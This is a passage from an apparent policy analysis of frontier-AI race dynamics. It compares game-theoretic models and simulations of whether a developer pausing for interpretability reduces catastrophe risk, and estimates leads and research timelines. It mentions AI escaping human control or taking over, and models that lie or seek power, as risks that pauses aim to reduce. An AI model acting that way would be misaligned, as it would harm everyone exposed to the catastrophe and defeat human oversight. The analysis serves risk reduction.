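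The version with a lag assumes that a model produces neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. But a model that speeds up its developer's research is valuable before release, which makes cheating more tempting. A model that could escape during testing is dangerous before release, which makes cheating less tempting. The limits in the table could therefore be too high or too low.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag, and that a firm could gain by committing to reveal its internal progress. If scaling depended on passing an interpretability test, evaluators would have to report both whether the company was training a more capable model and whether it had passed the test first. The second is harder to establish, and a rival that distrusted the evaluators' finding might treat legitimate progress as cheating.

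Faster detection does not always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that stop cannot restart, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the delay tends to be long, both firms may race forever, because one that stopped first would fall too far behind before its rival responded. But when Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that the other would never stop, faster detection has two opposing effects. It encourages a firm to stop first, since a sensible rival will soon follow, but it also encourages a firm to keep going until it has seen its rival stop, which can undermine a plan to stop together.

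In one example where trust is low, firms can agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average to arrive. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 periods, they cannot stop at all. If it takes less than that, one firm can profitably stop first. These figures assume a severe hazard and a particular kind of suspicion, so developers can't use them to decide how often to publish reports. But the example suggests that a small increase in transparency could be worse than no increase if news still doesn't arrive promptly and reliably.

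This result conflicts less than it seems to with the older one from Armstrong and colleagues, because the two concern different information. In Armstrong's model, teams become more reckless when they learn how capable their rivals are, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms mainly need to learn whether their rivals are still advancing. An evaluator could confirm that a company had paused without publishing how far ahead its models were.

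### If the safety threshold is interpretability

An interpretability condition fits the pacing strategy well. The threshold would be the highest capability level at which researchers understood models well enough to rule out catastrophic behaviour, and g would be the speed at which interpretability raised it. A firm that paced along the threshold would never build a model beyond its researchers' understanding.

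Frontier developers are probably above such a threshold already, since researchers can explain only a small part of what today's models do. They would have to pause until interpretability caught up, while the danger from existing models continued. In the running example, with a hazard of 10%, tied firms would wait together if interpretability took less than about 3.2 years to catch up and race if it took longer. At 6% they would wait at most about 11 months, and at 20% about 5.2 years. Amodei's 2025 estimate of five to ten years for reliable interpretability is longer than they would wait in nearly all of these cases.

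Faster interpretability progress would shorten the wait and make restraint more stable. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing would become possible at a hazard of 2% instead of 5%, and perpetual racing would stop being an equilibrium above 6% instead of 15%. If g were 0.1, those thresholds would be 9% and 27%. A developer that wants its rivals to join a pause therefore has a reason to publish its interpretability research, even if the research also helps the rivals commercially.

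But Fudenberg and Koh fix g in advance, so the firms cannot change it. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), safety knowledge grows faster when a developer devotes more of its computing power to safety research. In his calibration, quadrupling that share makes learning 1.5 times as fast. If interpretability works like this, a developer that pauses can shorten its own wait by moving computers and staff from capabilities to interpretability. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the hazard needed for pacing from 5% to 4%.

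A long pause might also slow interpretability, because researchers may need newer models to study or better AI assistants to help them. Gan allows the productivity of safety research to depend on the capability of the models available, though he holds it constant in his main calibration. Suppose tied firms expect interpretability to catch up in two years, but pausing halves its speed. They now face a four-year wait, longer than the 3.2 years they would accept at a hazard of 10%, so they race.

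It is unclear which effect is larger. A developer that pauses at the frontier still has models that researchers barely understand, so it seems unlikely to run seriously short of things to study in the first year. The objection becomes stronger if the pause lasts long enough for rivals to build models with quite different internals, because the developer could then be studying obsolete systems.

Interpretability matches the threshold imperfectly in other ways too. A well-understood model can still help terrorists, so the danger would not fall to zero below the threshold. The game-theoretic model also gives both firms the same threshold, but one company's interpretability tools may not work on another's systems. If the leader paused and published nothing, its rival might be no closer to understanding its own models.

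Perhaps the most serious difference is that the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see exactly where the threshold is. Real companies would argue about it. One might sincerely conclude that it understood its latest model and resume training, while the other might conclude that the first had cheated and begin to race. The threat that restrains both firms in the model would then turn a scientific disagreement into a race. An outside evaluator whose verdict both companies accepted could prevent this, even if the verdict was sometimes wrong.

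### A moratorium between states

The same reasoning may apply to governments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses takes maximum precautions and causes no catastrophe, though it may still lose to a rival that races. The contest ends when one of them succeeds.

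The states' choices depend on how far apart they are in capability, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the cost of a catastrophe against it. A cost of 3 means that losing control of superintelligence would be three times as bad as winning safely would be good. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these ranges:

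| Situation | Both race | Either outcome is stable | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | Cost below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, low uncertainty | Cost below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

A government that believed superintelligence might kill everyone could easily put the harm above 8.9, and would then pause even if its rival raced. Pausing is easier to justify when the loser keeps more of the benefits. It is also easier to justify when the technology is less predictable, because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

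Unequal states can also end up in a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Suppose the leading state would have a 95% chance of winning if both behaved alike, uncertainty is low, and the winner takes everything. The leader would pause whatever its rival did, because it would still probably win and would avoid the added danger. The state behind would race unless it put the cost of a catastrophe above 3.9. This is another case in which a leader may rationally hold back alone, though its restraint gives the follower an opening.

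In the paper's model, one side still eventually wins when both pause, so a "pause" is closer to slow development with full precautions than to a complete halt. The results therefore apply better to a pause that ends when developers meet an achievable condition than to an indefinite ban. The model also does not let states respond to each other during the race, and it represents all the danger with one simple number. The 15% comes partly from surveys of AI researchers and is, by the paper's own account, very uncertain.

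Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the danger seriously, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This evidence supports their claim only loosely, because a voter who worries about extinction may not want to lose a race with China, and a government can fund an institute without accepting any cost to its own companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

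If he is right about the prize, restraint is much harder. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nearly winner-takes-all race and concludes that racing is the only rational strategy, even when everyone shares the risk of extinction. Checks on each side's research slow the race during development but make its final stage less stable. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no final stage. A firm that gets ahead earns more but never wins outright, so its rival always has time to respond.

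*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes both how much there is to gain from winning and the idea that rivals will race regardless. It argues that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later add, with Rendall, that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if belief in a race takes hold. An American developer that cited China as its reason for dropping its interpretability condition could therefore help push China into racing.

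## Simulations: how much risk one developer's restraint removes

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses simulations in three papers from late 2026 to estimate how much safer everyone would be if a developer held back. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the simulated chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 57% if one of three racing developers nearly stops its research on more capable models, and to 6% if all three do. Most of the inputs are judgments, and the restraint Gan simulates differs from waiting for interpretability to catch up in ways that matter for this report's question.

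### The simulated race

The simulations cover the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts in nearly every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Each developer's computing power doubles every six months, and a developer at full speed devotes 50% of it to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Better models speed up research, so a developer makes the second half of the progress in about the last three months.

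The catastrophe is a loss of control over AI. Some of the danger comes from the existence of a model with a given capability, and it grows every month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows, and it depends on how far capability advances rather than how fast. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. A developer that slows down knows more when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer there, so slowing down helps only if the extra knowledge removes more risk than the extra time adds.

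In the simulations, a catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the future value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each ends up with a business of the same value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth three times as much as that business. A developer that arrives a year before two rivals, which arrive together, has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three arrive at the same time.

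Each developer chooses one research share and keeps it throughout. Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, it cannot react to its rivals, so the results apply only to unconditional restraint, not to promises that depend on what competitors do.

### What a month of delay has to achieve

Gan calculates how much a month of delay would have to reduce the danger for a developer to accept the delay. He measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the takeoff period. A cumulative hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.386.

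For a racing developer, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of developers, which is 3, and r is the rate at which they discount later income, 0.25% a month. The prize's share of all the value the developers would hold between them is π, or 0.5. The last symbol, κ (kappa), measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. Its value of 0.075 means that each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^0.075, or about 1.08. The hurdle is therefore

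3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%,

or about 8.3% a month.

Suppose one developer waits a month. It loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because its income comes later, and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. Its own models become safer, but they account for only a third of the danger, so its delay lowers cumulative hazard by a third as much as a month's delay by everyone would. A month's delay by everyone would therefore have to lower cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or 8.25%, for one developer to gain by waiting alone.

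Under a common rule, all three developers slow down together, so nobody's odds of winning change and everyone's models become safer. The gain in safety only has to make up for the 0.25% lost to discounting. A racing developer needs a gain 33 times as large to justify waiting. Starting from a 75% chance of catastrophe, it would refuse to wait a month even if the same delay by all three would lower that chance by two percentage points.

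In Gan's simulation, three racing developers each put 50% of their compute into capability research and complete the takeoff period in 18 months. If all three follow the rule that maximises their joint payoff, the share falls to 0.06% and the period lengthens to 69 months. So small a share is enough only because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling, reaching about 2,900 times its starting level by month 69. A real developer that stopped improving its models might struggle to pay for that growth.

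Gan chose κ so that racing developers would put half their compute into research; he did not measure it. He therefore assumes, rather than shows, that commercial rivalry makes companies race this fast, and works out how strongly the prize would have to reward speed for them to do so.

### One developer nearly stops

The table gives Gan's results when one developer keeps its research share low and the other two choose whatever share suits them. In each row, the common rule holds all three developers to the same share as the restrained developer.

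| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if it acts alone | Risk under a common rule | Part of the common rule's gain it achieves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

The 18-point fall in the last row has two causes, which are easy to separate because Gan gives each developer a third of the total hazard. At full speed, that is 1.386 ÷ 3 = 0.462 each. A developer that cuts its research to 0.06% lowers its own contribution to about 0.020. If its rivals carried on exactly as before, the total would be

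0.462 + 0.462 + 0.020 = 0.944,

and the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − e^(−0.944), or about 61%. About 14 of the 18 points therefore come from the restrained developer's own models, and only about 4 from its rivals slowing down. Restraint is worth something here even if nobody follows the example.

The rivals slow down because each now has nearly a one-in-two chance of winning the prize instead of one in three, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. But they also have a reason to speed up, since a month's head start changes the odds by more when only two developers are seriously competing. The value of the prize determines which effect is larger. By Gan's formulas, with one of the three out of the race entirely, the others would slow down if the prize were worth more than the business each keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it were worth less. Rivals don't respond to slight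 restraint at his baseline values, and would speed up if the prize were any smaller, so a developer shouldn't count on the 4 points.

It would also give up a lot for the other 14. Its rivals would finish in about 20 months and it would finish about four years later, with about a 1% chance of winning the prize. Even allowing for the lower risk of catastrophe, its expected payoff would be about a fifth lower than in the race, while each rival's would more than double. If all three slowed down together, each developer's payoff would more than triple. So a developer that cares only about its own payoff would prefer the common rule to racing, and racing to stopping alone. These figures also follow from Gan's formulas.

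### How much the inputs matter

The 75% is a judgment. Gan takes it and the 18-month takeoff period from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described in its subtitle as tentative. Other estimates are much lower. The forecasting team Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%.

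When Gan recalibrates the model to a 25% risk at full speed, the racing developer's hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, which is about 7 times the common rule's hurdle instead of 33 times. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%. If one developer nearly stopped and its rivals did not respond, the same arithmetic as before gives a risk of about 18.5%. This reduction is 6.5 points instead of 14, but it is a larger share of the common rule's reduction, about 30% instead of 20%.

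If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the developers would put more than half their compute into research even with no prize for coming first, because each would prefer its income sooner and count only its own share of the danger. So if companies believe the survey medians, removing the commercial prize might not slow them to a safer pace.

The reward for speed matters a great deal at higher levels of risk. With a 75% baseline, removing it would lower the risk to 12%, even if each developer still chose for itself. One way to remove it would be for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately, so that nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would then also advance everyone's models, and by Gan's calculation all of them would slow to the common rule's pace. One developer publishing alone would not produce this result, and delayed publication or secret research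 would restore some of the advantage. The calculation also leaves out foreign rivals and the danger of giving powerful methods to people who would misuse them.

One developer's restraint removes less risk when more developers share the hazard. If five developers shared it equally, a near-stop by one would lower a 75% risk only to about 67%, assuming the others did not respond. The gain also depends on treating each developer's models as a separate source of danger, which Fudenberg and Koh's model does not do.

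The comparison with 6% makes lone restraint look somewhat worse than it should, because few governments would impose a rule that delayed the finish from 18 months to 69. If the common rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, it could lower the risk from 75% only to 47%. A lone developer that nearly stopped would achieve about two thirds of that reduction, but only by giving up almost any chance of leading the industry.

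### What the restrained developer does with its computers

In the lone-restraint simulation, the developer gives its customers the compute it frees. Its safety share stays at 5%, and nothing it learns makes its rivals' models safer. The simulation therefore leaves out the research that an interpretability condition is meant to make time for, which could also help other developers.

The omission could easily matter more than the rivals' 4 points. In an invented example, the developer publishes interpretability findings that halve the hazard from each rival's models. If the rivals still scaled at full speed, the total hazard would be 0.231 + 0.231 + 0.020 = 0.482, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 38% instead of 61%.

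Rivals would probably use some of that extra safety to go faster. In Gan's simulation, if safety research becomes 25% more productive for all three developers and their speed stays the same, the risk falls from 75% to 63%. But the developers respond by raising their research shares from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. This cancels about a quarter of the benefit, so publishing would still be worthwhile.

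### A leader that pauses to do safety research

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan replaces the three equal developers with a leader and a follower, treated as rival countries. The leader can pause and move its research compute into safety, which is much closer to what an interpretability condition would require. The follower starts six months behind the leader and never slows down, and its safety knowledge grows half as fast.

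The leader can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. This is twice as long as the six-month gap because the follower makes most of its early progress by picking up the leader's ideas, and there are fewer left to pick up as it gets closer. If the follower's own research runs at a steady speed and copying at first adds u times as much, it needs

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

months to catch a halted leader for every month it is behind. With u = 4, this is 5 × ln 5 ÷ 4, or about 2.

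However, the 12 months are an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, and he fitted the follower to it. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and relied only on its own research, it would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months. Competing companies in one country may well be closer to that case than Gan's two countries are, so a company pausing alone would probably have less time.

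The leader's pause can remove most of the risk or very little of it, depending on what it does with the time and on what happens after it finishes:

| What the leader does | Risk if the danger ends when the first country finishes | Risk if each country's danger lasts until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives its compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |

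The middle column assumes that the first country to finish can protect everyone from the other's AI. In that case a lone pause works very well, because the leader's own models account for 67 of the 80 points of risk in the race. A 12-month pause by both countries would lower the risk only slightly further, to 27%. But pausing together lets them continue beyond 12 months, and the risk falls to 7% if they pause for two years and to 2.3% if they pause for three.

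If the leader can't provide that protection, the follower's AI will probably cause a catastrophe anyway. In that case, pausing helps far more if the leader also shares its safety knowledge. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47% if the leader paused, compared with 94% if it raced. A leader that waited for interpretability but kept the results secret would lose much of the benefit.

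The best time for the leader to pause is at the start of the takeoff period, while its models are still fairly safe and the research can protect every later model. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best time is about 15 months in, and the pause lowers the risk from 87% to 49%.

This is a problem for an interpretability condition that takes effect only when models advance beyond researchers' understanding. Gan tests a somewhat similar rule, a ceiling on monthly risk that makes the leader slow down whenever its models become too dangerous. The ceiling lowers the risk from 75% to 65% when the follower is ignored, but raises it from 80% to 97% when the follower races. The leader slows down late, when both countries have very capable models, which gives the follower's less protected AI more time to cause a catastrophe. An interpretability condition could have the same fault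 if its early tests were easy and its later ones hard. Making the first test demanding could reduce the problem.

Even a pause by both countries becomes harder to maintain over time. Computing power keeps growing while capability stands still, so a country that broke the agreement could advance faster than at the start. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. In Gan's main example, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating outweighs the agreement's benefits after about 19 months. If both countries also commit to equal safety research and can verify it, the agreement can last about 25 months. Shared interpretability work could be part of that commitment, though verifying that a country is doing useful research is harder than counting its chips.

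### How much a year of research is worth

All these results depend on how quickly safety research reduces danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) counts interpretability, alignment and testing as safety research, and treats the productivity of that research as the main unknown. He initially assumes that a month of research with the usual 5% of compute removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

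A developer that pauses and moves its research compute into safety has 11 times as much compute for safety as before. Because extra compute has diminishing returns, it learns only 2.16 times as fast. A year of research at this rate multiplies later hazard by e^(−12 × 0.0861 × 2.16), or about 0.11. If research were half as productive, the multiplier would be 0.33. The table shows the resulting catastrophe probability when the risk without a pause is 75% in every case.

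| Productivity of safety research | Later hazard left after a year's research | Catastrophe probability with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the assumed value | 4% | 10% |
| Assumed value | 11% | 20% |
| Half | 33% | 40% |
| A quarter | 57% | 54% |
| Zero | 100% | 70% |

Nobody has measured this productivity. Gan inferred the assumed value from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a certain kind of regulation would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. He treated that regulation as equivalent to a 12-month pause, so the finding that a pause helps a great deal is partly built into the model. The table is more useful for showing how much the benefit of a pause depends on research productivity. A year's pause removes 55 percentage points of risk if the judgment is right and 21 if research is a quarter as productive.

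Interpretability might be more or less productive than safety research as a whole. It might also progress unevenly, with years of little practical use followed by a method that reliably detects deception. The simulation assumes that knowledge grows steadily, so it probably overstates the value of a short wait that ends before such a breakthrough and understates the value of one that lasts just long enough to reach it.

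An early pause helps somewhat even if the research is useless, as the last row shows. The developer waits while its models are relatively safe, then passes through the dangerous levels faster because its compute has grown. Other ways of slowing down would be harmful in that case. Keeping research at 7.7% of compute throughout would raise the risk by about 5 points, because the developer would spend longer with dangerous models and learn nothing. A 12-month pause starting in month 15 would raise it by about 8 points.

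Gan also tests the worry that researchers need newer models to study, by letting productivity triple over the takeoff period while half of the knowledge becomes obsolete. The best time to start the pause then moves from the beginning to about month 9. Starting at month 9 leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for starting immediately, so a developer loses little by pausing early even if much of what it learns becomes obsolete.

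Gan tests whether a developer can meet a fixed safety standard before a rival catches up, which is the closest analogue in Gan's work to an interpretability condition. The standard is a monthly hazard of about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the standard, so research would have to halve it nearly six times. If the developer put all its compute into safety research, each halving would still take 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, for a total of about 17 months. A developer with a 12-month lead has 30 months to do this, including the 18 months that development takes anyway.

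If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the standard and the deadline. He finds one that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value, but the developer would have to spend a year on safety research alone, then repeat its original path with an eighth of its compute and put the rest into safety. Its customers would get nothing for 30 months. At the full assumed productivity, a less disruptive plan works. It begins with seven and a half months of safety research, and customers lose about half the value of two years' service. Few companies could survive either plan while their rivals kept selling, and a developer would have to choose one before it knew how productive its research would be.

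## Time estimates: the lead available and the time interpretability needs

A developer that waits alone for interpretability will stay at the frontier only if researchers meet its standard before a rival catches up. Most estimates of the lead are a year or less. Estimates of the time interpretability needs run from a few months to more than eight years, largely because people have different standards in mind.

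### How long a leader could wait

An American company's nearest rivals are other American companies, which by Amodei's account are rarely more than a few months apart. Much of the public argument, though, is about China. According to the summary of Amodei's position in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), AI companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, or those projects could pull ahead. That limit applies when American companies slow down together, and a company that slows down alone probably reaches its limit much sooner.

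Anthropic's descriptions of the gap with China have varied with what it was arguing for. In 2025 Amodei thought that well-enforced export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that without them the United States and China would reach powerful AI at the same time. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic writes that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese labs are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026, when the company was asking for tighter controls, it warned that Chinese rivals were closing the gap rapidly. By the end of November Amodei was arguing for slower development, and Mowshowitz summarises him as saying that the American advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions. These statements could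 all be true if the precautions take only a few months.

Gan assumes that a leading country could stop for about 12 months before the follower overtook it, an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project's work. The group doesn't sell AI models, so it has less reason to bias its estimate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), it argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long".

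A leader can't always stop for as long as its head start. In Gan's simulation, a well-equipped rival that relied on its own research could catch a halted leader in less time than the gap between them. An American company with a three-month lead might therefore lose it by stopping for less than three months.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model, could shorten the lead further. Anthropic blames unauthorised distillation for much of the Chinese progress. A company that stopped training but kept selling its best model would continue to supply those answers. Distillation alone might not put a rival ahead, but the rival could catch up sooner and then overtake the leader through its own research.

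A lead measured in months also changes when research speeds up, and METR found that Anthropic's research had sped up. If every developer now works twice as fast, a rival can make progress in three months that used to take six. If only Anthropic has sped up, its lead grows while it keeps working and starts to shrink when it pauses.

Bauschard complains that people rarely say which capability they mean when they talk about a lead. One country could have the better model for mathematics while the other used more AI in its factories. A company deciding how long to wait has to consider at least two leads: the time until a rival sells something its customers prefer, and the time until a rival builds something more dangerous than its own best model. The second is harder for outsiders to estimate because companies use new models internally before releasing them.

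### What a delay adds

Anthropic's decision to delay a pretraining run by at least six weeks probably delayed dangerous AI by much less than that. Lifland's median estimate is two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

The effect is small because the company's researchers keep finding better training methods during the delay, with help from their existing models, and the delayed run benefits from what they learn. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a run that starts six weeks late is equivalent to an on-time run with 23% more compute. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this accumulated progress an algorithmic overhang.

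Interpretability researchers therefore get six more weeks before that model exists, but only a few more days before AI becomes dangerous. An interpretability condition that stopped only pretraining would have the same weakness. To gain much time, it would also have to restrict research on better algorithms, or the use of new models in that research.

A waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days, or the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, does the latter. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of the takeoff period to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives. Lifland estimated the effect on two earlier milestones.

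| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A repeated wait has a much larger effect than one late training run, but researchers can keep working with their previous model, which Gould and Bostock point out is only slightly behind the new one. Suppose, for illustration, that better AI tools double the speed of research every six months. Researchers whose tools are two months out of date then work at 2^(−2/6), or about 79%, of the speed possible with the newest tools. Over a year they lose about two and a half months of progress, which is already longer than the two-month wait, plus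 a little more because slower research also delays the next set of tools.

Häggström made a cruder estimate. If AI is six generations away from escaping human control, and all progress stops for 14 days after each generation, the total delay is 84 days. This is more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure, mostly because he assumes that progress stops completely during each wait. He chose that assumption to favour Anthropic, but still thought the result pitiful.

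Lifland's delays are shorter than Gould and Bostock's at least partly because his milestones come earlier, so the lost time has less chance to build up. His figures are medians of wide distributions. He generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If companies waited only after major new models, the delay would presumably be shorter.

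Both sets of estimates come from the same group's model, so they are less independent than they look. The model depends heavily on the date when the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than do without AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they used to set this date with METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can handle, but were unsure what length would be enough. They now prefer to take the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtract 1, and estimate how long the result takes to double. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the result is 0.5, and three doublings bring it to 4, which means programmers work five times as fast. If the doubling time is wrong, the later dates will also be wrong, and the delays may be too.

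The 60-to-90-day wait is proposed for every frontier company, while the 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic so far. In either case, the figures are best read as the time a developer loses by waiting. The world gains that time only if the developer's close rivals wait too. If Anthropic waited 14 days after every model and so automated white-collar work four weeks late, any rival less than four weeks behind would automate it first.

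Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock reply that his current proposals would not provide that much time. If longer waits added delay at the rate implied by their two figures, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting about six months after each model. The AI Futures Project has discussed a longer wait, under which an AI could help with AI research only once at least nine months had passed since its training.

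annawang mentions that a wait could also last until a developer meets some condition, instead of a fixed number of days. This suggests a more practical form of interpretability condition. A developer could train a new model and study it freely, but keep it out of capability research until its interpretability team had passed a test on it. annawang prefers restricting the use of a model to blocking the next stage of training, partly to avoid the overhang and partly because developers would otherwise have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

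### How long interpretability needs

In April 2025, Amodei gave dates for two different standards of interpretability. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which was at most about 13 months away in December 2026. He also estimated that an "MRI for AI" was five to ten years away. This would be a check-up that works on very advanced AI and has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and the flaws that jailbreaks exploit. His estimate puts it between April 2030 and April 2035, or 40 to 100 months after December 2026.

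He had some reason for optimism. He writes that by 2025 researchers could trace a language model's thoughts and identify millions of the concepts inside it, neither of which they could do a year earlier. But if even a small model holds a billion concepts, the 30 million features that Anthropic had found in a medium-sized model were at most 3% of the total. Reaching a billion would take about five more doublings, and researchers would still have to work out how the features interact.

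The work interpretability teams have chosen since then suggests that a narrow standard is much closer than a broad one. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both turned to narrower problems, and Anthropic's now plans 6 to 18 months ahead. That range is weaker evidence than a forecast because it describes what the team has chosen to work on. Still, researchers who expected to explain a frontier model fully within a year or two would have had less reason to switch to narrower problems.

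Lifland is much more pessimistic than Amodei. He doubts that people are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up safety research. He is discussing alignment as a whole, though, and a developer might learn to detect a dangerous model well before it learned to build a safe one. His estimate is most relevant to an interpretability condition that becomes stricter as models improve, because tools that find hidden flaws in today's models might fail on a superintelligence, and the developer would then have to wait again.

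Amodei's "year or two" also concerns alignment, and he claims only that the time would greatly reduce the risk, which is compatible with needing many more years to make it very small. The sharper disagreement is over whether one country could make the risk very small on its own. Amodei wrote in November that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and because he rarely mentions international coordination in his essay, Lifland takes him to think that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough.

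Interpretability researchers may have little time to get ready. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows down. He relies largely on METR's report about Anthropic, which found a speed-up in AI research that the scenario *AI 2027* had projected for about March 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though Mowshowitz notes that there are many sceptics. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that one or two more years of scaling at the existing rate would probably produce his "country of geniuses".

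If Jurkovic's median and Amodei's bet are both right, superintelligence will arrive at least two years before the interpretability "MRI". A developer that kept scaling until early 2028 and then waited would need a lead of about that length, unless waiting sped up the research.

### Whether a paused developer could do the research

A developer that pauses scaling still has its existing models, which for now give interpretability researchers plenty to study. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

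A pause in scaling also frees compute that the developer can use for interpretability research, though this may help less than expected. In 2025 Amodei encouraged academics to join the field because many parts of interpretability don't need huge computational resources, and work of that kind would gain little from extra compute. In Gan's model, the extra compute makes safety research as a whole 2.16 times as fast. If it did the same for interpretability, a 12-month pause would produce about 26 months' worth of research.

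Experienced interpretability researchers may be scarcer than computers. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company could pause without firing its capability researchers, by moving them to alignment and product work. Their engineering knowledge of the models should help, but they will not become interpretability experts in a few weeks. In a three-month pause, much of the benefit would probably come from existing interpretability researchers, who would have more help. A longer pause would give the newcomers time to do useful interpretability work on their own.

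Moving others to product work and continuing to sell existing models would help protect revenue. Interpretability might bring in some money too. Lenders, for example, must by law be able to explain some mortgage decisions, so they cannot use AI that nobody can explain for those decisions. In 2025, Amodei planned to use interpretability to give Anthropic a commercial advantage in markets like this. Such sales seem unlikely to replace the revenue lost if customers left for a much better model, especially while the company still had to pay for computing power.

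wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, warns that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, and that a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter" from which it would be hard to restart. This is an argument against stopping the whole field. If one company paused, investors could simply put their money into its rivals. The field would then carry on, but the company might struggle to raise enough to rejoin it.

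Irving would limit this danger by having the company resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause. The company could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. But such a pause would last only as long as the company was willing to wait for rivals to respond, which could be much less time than the research needs. Irving also warns that firms rarely act on ambiguous evidence about one another's intentions, so the company might struggle to decide when the pause had failed.

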